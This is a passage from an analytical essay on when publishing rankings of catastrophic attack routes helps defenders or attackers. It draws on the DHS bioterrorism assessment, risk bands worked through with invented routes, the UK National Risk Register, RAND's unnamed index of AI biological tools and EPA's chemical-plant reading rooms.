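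Parnell and his co-authors, all members of the committee, apply the criticism to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They argue that experts using the DHS method would have given a small probability to the choice of target and another to the choice of weapon, and that the product would have been so small that the danger looked insignificant. This is a little unfair to the method, because any one detailed plot is unlikely in advance and the assessment added up a great many of them. The objection still has merit, because an attacker chooses target and weapon together, with the damage in mind.

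The committee also found mistakes in the mathematics of repeated attacks, and epidemic models that required data nobody had. It complained that it could not recover the expected numbers of deaths because it did not know what number DHS had divided the scores by. Dividing every score by the same number preserves the ranking but hides how large the top-ranked danger is, which a government needs to know before deciding how much to spend. The committee thought the rankings were probably skewed, by an amount it could not assess.

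DHS (2008) rejected much of this in a response to a draft of the review. It said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had taken terrorists' aims into account. It accepted only one of the alleged mathematical errors, which it said had not affected the results. It also said that the committee had criticised the wrong disease model, since the 2006 assessment had used that type for only 6 of the 28 agents. A simpler method that DHS had run in parallel confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the priorities. This is some evidence that the ranking was not just a product of the event tree, although DHS carried out both analyses and at least a fifth of the priorities were not confirmed.

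DHS had a stronger argument about what attackers know. The committee's models assume that a terrorist can tell which choices will do the most harm. DHS pointed out that even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict this. An analyst would need to know what consequences the terrorist expects, and there was hardly any evidence about that. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) similarly criticises such assessments for usually concentrating on vulnerabilities and worst cases and paying little attention to what is known about actual adversaries. A model that assumes the attacker always chooses his best option could worsen this neglect.

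The dispute matters for publication because attackers who can't work out the best choice themselves have more to gain from an accurate public ranking. The DHS defence of its method is therefore also an argument for keeping the results classified.

### Errors in a secret ranking

The committee believed that ordinary peer review or regular checks by an independent panel would almost certainly have revealed the problems earlier. This suggests that a secret ranking needs some substitute for the critics that secrecy excludes, though it doesn't prove that secrecy caused the problems, because open assessments contain mistakes too. International Security's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* reports that intelligence analysts who assess biological threats have only limited, improvised contact with scientific advisers, and that many assessments put too much weight on narrow technical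 details.

An uncorrected error can make a ranking worse for defence than no ranking. Suppose analysts confuse A with C, so the government defends C. Attackers who choose at random succeed 3.52 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 3.36 per cent if the government had also chosen at random. Attackers who already know the true order choose A and succeed 10 per cent of the time.

If the government publishes its mistaken ranking, a critic might notice the error and persuade it to defend A instead. Attackers can then read the corrected order and choose B, where they succeed 4 per cent of the time. That is an improvement if more than about 7 per cent of attackers already knew the order, so there can be a strong case for publishing a ranking to get it corrected even when few attackers are well informed. A trusted reviewer who found the same error in private would do better, because attackers'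 average success rate would be 2.4 per cent if none of them knew the order and would reach 4 per cent only if all of them did.

The DHS review was close to this second arrangement. Committee members read the classified report, and their published account illustrates the ranking with a chart of fictitious data, so outsiders could judge the method without seeing the actual ranking. DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later updates. Parnell and colleagues were not satisfied with the 2008 update because they thought its refinements would not change the committee's findings.

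Lewis and colleagues describe a case that also supports limited sharing. In 2013 researchers reported a new toxin that existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence for safety, which also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. Selected specialists at other laboratories then received samples of the organism, and their tests contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The correction did not depend on publishing the sequence.

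### How far experts agree

Reviewers can correct a ranking's arithmetic, but the ranking also depends on judgements that may have no right answer to check against. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of experts on the danger from biological weapons. The survey was done when the US government was expecting an analysis of the risks of certain biological research, including the possibility that publication would make weapons easier to develop. The paper points out that such an analysis must first establish how likely biological weapons are to threaten national security and how open legitimate research is to misuse, and it calls this kind of assessment "fraught with uncertainty".

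Experts who disagree about the overall danger may still rank the routes the same way. If one expert thinks each of the five invented routes is ten times less likely to work than another expert does, they still agree on the order. They would disagree about how much to spend on defence, but not about where to spend it first. A survey that asks only about the overall danger therefore can't show whether experts would rank the routes alike.

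Disagreement about particular routes is more damaging, because one dissenter and the choice between two standard methods can decide which route comes first. Suppose three experts each give route A a 10 per cent chance and route B a 4 per cent chance, while a fourth gives A 1 per cent and B 30 per cent. B ranks first if the analysts use the mean (10.5 per cent against 7.75 per cent), but A ranks first if they use the median (10 per cent against 4 per cent).

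A ranking that gives only the order hides this uncertainty from defenders and attackers alike. Defenders may spend all their resources on a route that ranks first only because of an artefact, and attackers may choose the same route. A ranking is much more useful to its customers when it includes ranges, as the DHS charts do. When the ranges for two routes overlap heavily, there is little basis for ranking one above the other.

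Caution about information hazards can make it harder to narrow such differences. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, these concerns led the organisers of a later forecasting tournament to keep a question about catastrophic risks from engineered and natural pathogens out of the main event. They asked it in a separate one-off survey, at the beginning and the end. That kept the topic out of the main discussion, but forecasters who don't discuss a question have less chance to correct one another.

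### When publication favours defence

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the most systematic account of when publishing hazardous knowledge makes people safer. It was written for AI researchers but draws its comparisons from software, locks, biology and nuclear engineering.

They ask whether an attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether he can understand and apply it. The actors who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. The same middle group gains most from a ranking. Unusually, a ranking takes no skill to understand, although using it may take a great deal.

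Their conditions on the defender's side are less familiar:

- Defenders did not already know about the problem and would not soon have found it.
- Publication brings more people or organisations to work on a solution.
- An effective solution is possible.
- People can adopt it widely without great cost or difficulty.

Flaws in software often meet these conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users receive it automatically over the internet. Physical systems are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of replacing them, which building owners would have had to do one system at a time. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, since plans for making one are of almost no help to someone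 trying to survive one.

The invented routes show why the last two conditions matter. If the best available defence reduces A only from 10 to 9 per cent, attackers who choose at random succeed 3.8 per cent of the time, but those who have read the ranking still choose A and succeed 9 per cent of the time. Publication then more than doubles attackers' chance of success, however many people it persuades to work on the problem. If an excellent defence exists but only half of the vulnerable sites install it, attackers who can tell which sites lack it will go to those, where A still works 10 per cent of the time.

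Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss earlier work by Shapiro and Siegel on when states should publish information that terrorists might use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. Shapiro and Siegel concluded that the effect of publishing depends on how likely terrorists are to have the information already, and on how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses. Whether a ranking is worth publishing may therefore depend partly on whether the country will act on it.

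Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set aside the common argument that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing, even though a strict calculation of counterfactual help would include it. Researchers would instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible if several institutes are each about to release a similar ranking, since each could otherwise use the others as an excuse. It is less convincing when another group's ranking has already appeared and nobody can withdraw it.

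They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with potential for misuse makes people less secure in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They call their analysis preliminary, and it leaves out benefits of publication unrelated to security. Their framework gives no general answer for rankings, but under it the publisher has to name the people who will build a defence because of the publication.

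### Whether broad defences make the order unnecessary

*Broad-spectrum defences* might avoid the whole problem, because they work against many routes and choosing them doesn't depend on the exact order of the ranking. In biosecurity, Bakerlee and Alexanian's examples are cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and vaccine technology that manufacturers can quickly adapt to a new disease. They suspect that priorities rarely depend on the details of speculative future threats, because the best response is often something people already planned to do.

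They base this on their own experience of setting priorities, mostly using historical examples, and they offer it as a wager. The claim is also about the *details* of threats that nobody has yet carried out. Officials who don't need those details could still need to know which of several familiar routes is most practical.

To test the stronger claim that the order is also unnecessary, suppose a government can buy a measure that halves the success of every route for the price of one specific defence. Attackers who choose at random would then succeed 2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent if the government had spent the money on defending A. The broad measure is better against them, and choosing it requires no ranking. But attackers who know the order would still choose A and succeed 5 per cent of the time, whereas if the government had defended A, they would choose B and succeed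 4 per cent of the time. Against these attackers, a broad measure at the same price is better than defending A only if it cuts every route's chance of success to less than 40 per cent of its original level.

A broad measure can also have a gap. If it halves the chance of success on routes B, C, D and E but does nothing about A, random attackers succeed 3 per cent of the time and informed ones still succeed 10 per cent. Officials who had never compared the routes might not realise how much the gap mattered. If the government later finds money for a second measure, it can use the ranking to decide where to spend it. Once the chance of success on every route has been halved, a specific defence on A lowers the best remaining chance to 2 per cent, while the same defence on any other route leaves it at 5.

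Real defences vary in the same way. The National Research Council committee noted that vaccines, radiation sensors and chemical sensors mostly help against one class of threat, while communication systems and recovery preparations can reduce the damage from all of them. A vaccine may protect against only one disease, so a government that can't buy every vaccine has to choose among them. Bakerlee and Alexanian's advice therefore works best for early spending on general measures and for the newcomers they wrote it for. They accept that people who can develop countermeasures may sometimes need to know about a specific threat, and suggest disclosing it carefully to a small number of them.

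Even when the order matters, few people may need to know it. A handful of officials can use a private ranking to choose which vaccines to buy. If thousands of building owners have to replace their locks, somebody must tell them publicly, but they only need to know what to install, not how the route those locks guard against compares with the other four.

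## Publishing only broad categories and risk bands

Building owners don't need the ranking because somebody else has already turned it into an instruction. A firm planning its own security budget, or a scientist checking the government's priorities, needs something closer to the ranking. Publishers often try to serve these readers through *abstraction*, which means giving less specific information, such as a category instead of a specific route or a risk band instead of an exact rank.

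### Five levels of detail

Burglary is again a harmless example. Suppose a security consultant discovers that a particular tool easily opens one common model of lock. She could publish her finding at any of the five levels in the table, and each level also has the losses listed above it.

| Level | What she publishes | What a burglar no longer learns | What a householder or the police can no longer do |
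|---|---|---|---|
| Specific method | This model of lock opens with this tool | Nothing lost | Nothing lost |
| Type of method | Burglars often defeat the locks on back doors | Which lock to look for and which tool to use | Replace the faulty model |
| Capability needed | Successful burglars tend to be skilled with locks | Where to use the skill | Decide which door to strengthen |
| Broad category | Burglary is a serious risk to homes | Which skill to acquire | Watch for people acquiring that skill |
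| Total risk | Households lose a certain amount each year to burglary, fire and everything else | Whether burglary is worth trying | Choose between a burglar alarm and a smoke alarm |

Publishing the type of method instead of the specific method removes most of the data hazard, because a burglar would still have to find the weak lock himself. Most defenders lose little, because a stronger back door helps whatever the fault was. The manufacturer needs to know the exact fault, but the consultant can report it privately. A figure for total risk doesn't help a burglar, but it can only help a householder decide how much to spend, not what to buy.

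The capability level is hard to place in the sequence because one skill may serve many methods. Someone skilled with locks can open front doors, garages and safes, so police who watch for that skill may catch burglars whose methods nobody foresaw. But a would-be burglar who reads that this skill matters most learns what to study.

### How much a band hides

A publisher can also name the routes but blur their order, by listing those in the top band without saying how they compare. An attacker who knows nothing else then picks one of them at random:

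**Expected success from a band = the sum of its routes' chances of success ÷ the number of routes in it**

The table applies this to the invented routes A to E. In the last column, a defender who has read only the published band picks one of that band's routes at random and pays for a defence that cuts the route's chance of success to a fifth. The attackers in that column have read nothing and choose at random among all five routes.

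| Routes in the published top band | Attacker's chance of success | His gain over a random choice | Successes the defence prevents per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 6 points | 1.60 |
| A and B | 7% | 3 points | 1.12 |
| A, B and C | about 5.7% | about 1.7 points | 0.91 |
| A, B, C and D | 4.75% | 0.75 points | 0.76 |
| All five | 4% | none | 0.64 |

A band of two halves the attacker's gain. Unfortunately, it also halves the defender's. Compared with choosing at random, knowing that A comes first lets the defender prevent an extra 0.96 successes per 100 attempts, and knowing only that A and B are in the top band lets him prevent an extra 0.48. With a band of three, both sides keep about 28 per cent of what the full ranking would have given them. The shares match because each side's gain is proportional to how far the band's average exceeds the average for all five routes. **Blurring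 the order does not by itself favour defence.**

Publishing only a risk band can favour defence if the people who pay for defences see the full ranking privately. They can still choose A, while attackers who read the public version succeed 7 per cent of the time instead of 10. A band can also help when defenders have money for everything in it, because a government that will defend both A and B doesn't need to know which ranks first. This suggests that a band should include about as many items as its readers are likely to pay to defend.

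A risk band with only one member hides nothing, because telling an attacker that the top band contains only A gives them the same 10 per cent as telling them that A comes first.

Wider bands also protect less against attackers who already know something. Suppose an attacker leans towards A, with a 60 per cent chance of choosing it and a 10 per cent chance of choosing each other route. If he learns that the top band is A and B, he drops the other three and keeps his relative preference for A over B, which raises his chance of success from 7 to about 9.1 per cent. The band therefore adds about 2.1 points, compared with 3 for the full ranking. An attacker who can try two different routes can try both members of the band, so his chance is 13.6 per cent whether or not he knows their order.

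### From the UK's classified assessment to its public register

The UK's National Risk Register is based on the classified National Security Risk Assessment. Older guidance for that assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made public, generally required evidence that a risk had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year before it could be included. An attack could be included without such an estimate if there was credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable to it.

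The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives the cut-offs for the likelihood and impact scores, here with deaths as the measure of impact.

| Score | Chance that it happens in the assessment period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |

The assessment period is two years for attacks and five for accidents and natural hazards because malicious threats can change much more quickly, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). All of them appear on the same grid, which makes it slightly misleading. If the danger stays constant, a 5 per cent chance over two years is about 12 per cent over five, so an attack is more likely in any given year than an accident at the same point on the grid.

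Most of the abstraction happens after the scoring. The government plots most risks individually, but it groups a number of the most sensitive ones by theme and plots each group as a single point, at the average of its members' scores. The 2025 register covers 89 risks, but its grid has only 70 points. Coastal, river and surface-water flooding each have their own point, while several attacks may share one. The register still describes many of the grouped attacks on separate pages, so a reader can see which attacks officials are considering and roughly how they rate the group, but not which attacks scored highest.

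Attacks also get less space than accidents. Of the 19 entries under terrorism in the 2025 edition, 16 have one page each, while nearly all the accidents have two. Some entries have no score. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*, a review of the 2023 edition, noted that attacks on the UK or its partners were unscored and called this understandable in an unclassified document. In 2025 the government also withdrew its score for one malicious risk and said so in a table of changes, which is honest but draws attention to the missing score.

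Averaging can mislead defenders as well as attackers. Suppose a group contains one attack with a 10 per cent chance of happening, which scores 4, and another with a 0.5 per cent chance, which scores 2. If officials average the two scores, as the register's wording suggests, the group scores 3 and appears to have a 1 to 5 per cent chance. But if the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 10.5 per cent. Because the scale is logarithmic, averaging the scores gives the likelier attack too little weight.

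Fixed cut-offs can also isolate a route by accident. If a publisher applied the British likelihood bands to the invented chances of success, A would be alone in the 5–25 per cent band, which would reveal it as the most practical route. B, C and D would fall in the band below, with E exactly on that band's lower edge. (This borrows only the cut-offs, since the British percentages also reflect whether anybody will make an attempt.) Merging A's band with the one below would solve this, but readers could no longer compare the ranking with others that use the standard bands.

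### Why the register became more open

Earlier public versions were coarser. The UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*, an old summary of a national security assessment, sorted the most important risks into three tiers and put four in the top tier. According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, the 2023 register was the first since the series began in 2008 to follow the structure and content of the classified assessment. The government called its new approach "transparent by default" and said it had left out highly sensitive information in only a small number of cases, for national security or commercial reasons.

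The UK government's main argument for openness was that other people have to do much of the preparation. In its *Foreword* (2023), ministers argued for being more open than ever because government could not deal with the risks alone. The 2025 foreword adds that openness lets people scrutinise the assessments and challenge the government to act differently. Neither foreword gives an example of a defence or a correction that greater openness produced.

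The Cabinet Office says that local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services and other responders in each area, use the classified version of the assessment. Businesses and most other readers of the public register don't have that access. The government can therefore publish less precise scores for the most sensitive attacks while the main emergency planners still see the exact ones, and a band favours defence under those conditions.

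The UK government published the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the government added seven risks and removed one, bringing the total to 95. The accompanying guide still uses the phrase "transparent by default", but says some highly sensitive areas are "not published or individually listed". It separately lists the most significant risks under twelve headings, mixing attacks with accidents and natural hazards. This list would help an attacker much less than a ranking of practical routes, because it combines likelihood with impact and several of its headings cover many different events.

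### Ranking capabilities instead of routes

The National Academies' 2018 report, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, stays mostly at the level of capabilities, with its committee applying the four factors to what the technology might allow someone to do. The committee claimed that the detail was not "enabling", which, in terms of the five levels, means that the report stops before the specific method.

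Factors can remain useful after the ratings are out of date, because defenders can apply them to newer technologies. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies report on AI-enabled biological tools, says readers can use it together with the 2018 framework.

A rating that combines several factors also hides how practical each route is. In the invented example, D ranks first by average harm per attempt. An attacker who wants only to succeed and chooses D has a 2 per cent chance, half of what he would have by choosing at random. An attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible benefits from the ranking, because D causes an average of 4.0 units of harm per attempt, compared with 1.76 for a random choice. Whether combining the factors makes a ranking safer therefore depends on what the likely attackers want, and for catastrophes it seems unwise to assume that they don't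 care about the scale of the harm.

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (PLOS Computational Biology, 2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argued more explicitly for working at the capability level. Many biosecurity rules rely on lists of named pathogens, but Pannu and colleagues recommended that tests of AI models trained on biological data look for dangerous capabilities instead. They took categories of sensitive research that scientists and US policymakers had already identified and matched each one with examples of what an AI model might be able to do.

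Their reasons have more to do with better defence than secrecy. Modern biotechnology often uses parts of organisms to confer new traits, so a list of whole organisms can miss a danger. A list can also give people a false sense of security and make them less watchful for anything that isn't on it. They cite an earlier National Academies panel that thought it futile to predict exactly how future terrorists or states would misuse biology. If the panel was right, defenders lose little by giving up such detailed predictions, which weren't reliable anyway.

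Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that lists are clear and easy to follow, and that they remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms, for example through export rules. A customs officer can check a shipment against a list of names but can't easily check it for a capability.

Pannu and colleagues set testing priorities by the scale of possible harm, because testing a model for every conceivable misuse would take too much effort. This probably reveals less to an attacker than ranking by practicality would. A list of capabilities would reveal much more if it also included how close each one was to working.

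The paper also acknowledges that its capabilities are "generic" and that somebody still has to translate them into standard tests. The few published studies of AI and biological risk have tested for different dangers under different assumptions, and without concrete measurements the results could be subjective and inconsistent. Testers therefore need at least one more level of detail, closer to the type of method. Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure channel through which developers who keep their tests private because of information hazards could share them with each other and with governments. Testers could then see the details while the public sees only the capabilities.

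### Categories that are too broad to direct defence

The top impact score in the UK register begins at just over 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit. An event that kills 2,000 people gets the same score for deaths as one that kills 2 million. This is good enough for a register that also covers rail accidents and storms, but most catastrophe routes would fall in the top band and get the same score. A government with only the public scores would have no basis for spending more on the larger danger.

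A single heading can also cover too many different things. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem rather than a sudden emergency. That entry is one line in a list and covers the use and capability of AI in general, so an emergency planner can't rehearse a response to it. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which officials first kept classified and later published, has about four pages on AI.

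A common remedy is a more detailed companion document. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) gives planners in England a more detailed view of health risks than the national register does. Specialists can use the detailed document while everyone else reads the broad one, but if both are public, an attacker can read the detailed one too.

Defenders don't always benefit from more detail, however. Before 2023 the government based the register's pandemic planning scenario on a disease like influenza, reasoning that such a plan would also largely work for other respiratory diseases. After COVID-19 it adopted a more generic scenario that covers a wider range of possible diseases. Officials also plan for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. A hospital preparing for an emergency needs to know roughly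 how many patients to expect, but often needs to know much less about why they are ill or injured. Leaving out detail therefore tends to hinder planning the response to a catastrophe less than it hinders preventing one, because prevention usually means blocking a particular route.

### Categories that are still narrow enough to direct an attacker

Accidents and natural hazards don't help conceal the attacks in a risk band, because they aren't options for an attacker. If one cell of a risk grid contains a flood, a storm, a rail accident and a single type of attack, an attacker has only one entry to consider. To judge how much a band conceals, a publisher should count only the entries that somebody could carry out deliberately.

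The same problem can arise inside a category. Suppose a published category contains A and fifteen other routes that never work. An attacker who picks from it at random succeeds about 0.6 per cent of the time, but a specialist might see that only A is feasible and so have a 10 per cent chance. The broad label conceals A only from people who can't tell the routes apart, who are also the least likely to carry one out.

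Comparing editions of a risk register can reveal assessments that a single edition conceals. In 2025 the UK government lowered the likelihood score of one group of attacks from 4 to 3 without saying which assessments had changed. Outsiders who know from other sources that circumstances have changed for only one attack in a group can work out which assessment changed and in which direction. The government now reassesses risks continuously instead of all at once, which keeps the register current but may make it more common for a single attack to change a group's score.

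Publishers can also undo each other's caution. One institute might announce an unordered top band of A and B, while another announces A and C. An attacker who reads only the first list succeeds 7 per cent of the time, and one who reads only the second succeeds 6.5 per cent of the time. An attacker who reads and trusts both will notice that only A appears on both lists, which brings his chance of success back to 10 per cent.

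## Publishing the findings but withholding names and data

An attacker can compare two institutes' lists only if the lists include names. Some publishers explain their method and give totals and trends, but leave out the names and entries that would direct somebody to a particular route. *Redaction* means cutting names or passages from a document that is otherwise public. *Withholding* means not publishing a result at all, or giving it only to selected readers. Publishers often do both, releasing a redacted version to the public and giving the full one to officials.

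With the invented routes A to E, withholding names protects better than a risk band does. If a publisher announces only that it compared five routes and put two in the top band, an attacker who knows nothing about the routes gains nothing, whereas naming A and B would have raised his chance of success from 4 to 7 per cent. Officials who hold the full list can still defend A. Other readers can't choose a defence from the announcement, but they can learn how serious the danger is and whether it is growing, which may be enough to win funding for the officials who have the list.

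### An index of tools that leaves out their names

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, took roughly this approach in their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools (2025). The Index rates software rather than catastrophe routes. It assesses which AI models that predict or design biological molecules and sequences someone could most seriously misuse. These models can also speed up drug discovery and vaccine development.

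*Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026), a set of webinar slides from RAND Europe, describes how the analysts chose which tools to assess. They found 890 tools in a literature search, 196 through expert suggestions and 45 in a targeted search. These add up to 1,131, the total on the slides, although *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites the Index and gives 1,107. The analysts shortlisted 367 tools that might be at the frontier of the field and assessed 57 of them. For each, they combined their judgements of its capabilities relevant to misuse and of its maturity and availability.

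RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they should be followed up case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

Of the 57 tools assessed, 23 per cent are red, which Zakaria's slides describe as "nearly 1 in 4". That share does not necessarily hold for all 1,131 tools, because the analysts chose the 57 to cover a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse, not at random. If every other tool were harmless, the red ones would make up about 1 per cent of the total. If the others were just like the 57, there would be about 258 red tools. The totals alone don't show which case is closer to the truth.

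Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not name the tools it assessed, which they interpret as a deliberate precaution against information hazards. This is their own interpretation, in a short hackathon paper, but it fits with RAND's later plans to reserve detailed assessments for governments. Manlangit and colleagues followed the same practice, publishing their code but withholding the data files that linked particular tools to risks.

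These names warrant particular caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same 23 per cent, which it attributes to a recent study, and adds that 61.5 per cent of the tools in that group were fully open source. For a group of 13, that is 8. Anyone can download an open-source tool, so a list of those eight names would be very close to a list of downloads. With most rankings, an attacker who learns which route is best still has to acquire the means. Here the name could lead him straight to one of them, although he would still need everything else the route requires.

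Even without the names, the total shows that restricting access would come too late for most of the red tools because, as Zakaria points out, nobody can recall a tool after its open-source release. A legislator can conclude that some defences have to work at a later stage without knowing which eight tools they are. But a developer can't tell from the total whether its own tool is on the list.

### Public summaries and restricted assessments

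RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it plans to update continuously. A public website will show high-level summaries and charts, and RAND will keep the more detailed dashboards and assessments for "trusted government audiences". Eventually, automated web searches will look for new tools, and a language model will use their technical descriptions to help prioritize them for expert review. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools and find voluntary safeguards. It stresses that the calculator's results won't be a safety certificate.

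As with risk bands, this favours defence if the people who pay for defences see more than an attacker does. How well it works depends on who counts as trusted. The 1,131 tools came from 76 countries, and the 57 came from 24. Governments that don't get the detailed assessments can't use them to regulate developers in their own territory. If RAND shares the assessments with all of these governments, one of them may itself be a capable actor.

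More readers also mean more chances of a leak. If each reader had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the list in a given year, a list with 10 readers would have about a 10 per cent chance of leaking that year, and a list with 100 readers about a 63 per cent chance. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but it is hard to add readers without raising the risk, and a publisher can't withdraw a leaked list.

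The opposite problem is that officials who are allowed to read restricted information may be afraid to. This happened in the United States, where the government has argued for more than 25 years over how much to reveal about dangerous chemical plants.

### The worst-case scenarios of American chemical plants

In 1984 a chemical release in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,000 people. After that and several large accidents in the United States, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1990 to require the most hazardous plants to prepare risk management plans, and to make those plans public. Each plan had to include an *off-site consequence analysis*, which estimates how many people around the plant a hypothetical release could affect, including in the worst case, but not how likely the release is.

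EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000) explains that the agency relied partly on public access to the programme's plans, instead of new requirements for specific safety measures, to push companies to reduce their risks. The agency intended to put all the plans on the internet, as many members of an advisory subcommittee had recommended.

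Critics feared that terrorists and other criminals could use a large searchable database to choose targets. Each entry covered one plant, and the plant's neighbours had a legal right to see it. But a computer could have sorted all the entries by the number of people at risk, producing a national ranking that nobody had intended to create. The ranking would not have shown whether an attack would succeed.

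EPA agreed to leave the worst-case sections off the internet, but recent changes to the Freedom of Information Act might still have forced it to release them in electronic form. Congress therefore passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which President Clinton signed that August. It temporarily exempted the analyses from freedom of information requests. It also required the government to assess how much posting the analyses online would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and how far disclosure would encourage companies to prevent accidents. The Justice Department assessed the risk of crime, and EPA assessed the effect on accident prevention.

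EPA firmly favoured disclosure. Plants in the programme had reported about 1,900 serious accidents in five years, which killed 33 people and injured 8,300. As evidence that publicity works, EPA cited an older public inventory of toxic emissions, in which reported emissions had fallen by 43 per cent since 1988 while industrial production rose by 28 per cent. EPA acknowledged that other factors probably contributed to the fall, and that it could not calculate how many accidents disclosure would prevent. It was also assessing a policy it had designed. Its case is still fairly strong because the accidents were already happening while the attack was hypothetical, though a single successful attack could have killed far more than 33 people.

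### Reading rooms

In August 2000 EPA and the Department of Justice issued a joint rule that avoided both extremes. According to EPA, the government set up 55 reading rooms in federal buildings across the country. Under the conditions in EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, visitors may read worst-case scenarios and take notes, but may not remove or photocopy the scenarios. Each visitor can see those for up to ten plants a month, located anywhere in the country.

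The rule therefore restricts comparison between facilities much more than access to the facts about any one of them. The programme covers nearly 12,000 facilities, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*. At ten facilities a month, one visitor would need about 100 years to read about all of them.

The invented routes show roughly what such a limit does. Suppose an attacker can look up the chances of only two of the five, picks those two at random, and attempts the better one. Four of the ten possible pairs include A, which succeeds 10 per cent of the time. In the other six pairs, his best option is B three times, C twice and D once. On average he succeeds 6 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent if he had looked up nothing and 10 per cent with the full ranking, so the limit removes two-thirds of the ranking's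 benefit to him.

A defender who had to choose among all five routes would lose the same two-thirds. But someone who lives beside a plant wants to know about that plant, and she can find out in a reading room. The scheme's best feature is probably that it limits comparison, which an attacker needs most, while leaving a resident with most of what she needs.

EPA's assessment, completed before the reading rooms existed, gives reasons to doubt that residents would use them. People rarely sought hazard data that they had to request on paper. Local emergency planning committees received about 3,500 requests a year for information on hazardous chemicals at about 560,000 facilities, or one request for every 160 facilities. Very few people came to the public meetings that companies held to explain their worst-case scenarios, even when they were personally invited.

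Residents seem to want comparisons. Scorecard, a website run by the campaign group Environmental Defense, used the emissions inventory to rank each plant within its county, its state and the country. It drew more than half a million page views a month, while another site with the raw data drew 240,000 searches a year. A page view is not the same as a search, so the gap is smaller than it looks. EPA expected similar comparisons of the worst-case data to put pressure on the companies that came out badly. Communities lost that pressure when the government put the data in reading rooms, because a resident who knows only that her local plant could affect, for example, 20,000 people can't tell whether that is unusual.

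The law had allowed officials to see the data from the start, and to discuss it with the public. Many refused even to obtain it because they were afraid of disclosing something by accident, although the law punished only wilful disclosure. RAND's trusted readers could react the same way if the penalties are severe or the rules unclear.

### An online tool that lasted a year

EPA later became more open again, at least about the less sensitive parts of the plans. On 1 March 2024 it launched an online Public Data Tool, according to the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025). EPA's *Accessing RMP Data* describes the tool as an easier way for the public to review certain hazard information, such as the names of the regulated substances at a plant. Environmental Health News reports that the tool also included safety records.

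The American Chemistry Council and other industry groups, citing security, asked EPA to "shut down and remove" the tool immediately, as quoted in a Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters letter (2025). *Trump's EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025), an investigation by the news site the Lever carried in Jacobin, reports that EPA did so late on a Friday in April 2025. In the same report, an EPA spokesperson said the agency was re-evaluating the tool.

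The security argument may have been sincere. A map of hazardous plants makes a search easier, and concern about this dates back at least to the 1999 law. But the same groups were also lobbying to weaken the safety rules, and a company with a poor safety record has its own reasons to want fewer people to see it. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, because the details that would justify secrecy are also withheld.

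The information stayed public after the tool was removed. Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource* reports that the coalition put a map of the plants on its own website, which it updates about once a week. Withholding data works much better before publication than after, because once the data are out, the government loses its influence over how they appear and other people can add whatever context they like.

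The older reading-room scheme has outlasted the tool. EPA sought to renew the scheme's official approval before it ran out in November 2025, and was still offering access to the scenarios in reading rooms in May 2026. NewsJunkie's *Prairie Fire Newsletter 7*, a partisan source, says EPA proposed in February 2026 to roll back the programme's newer requirements, including some on information for the public.

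### Working out what is missing

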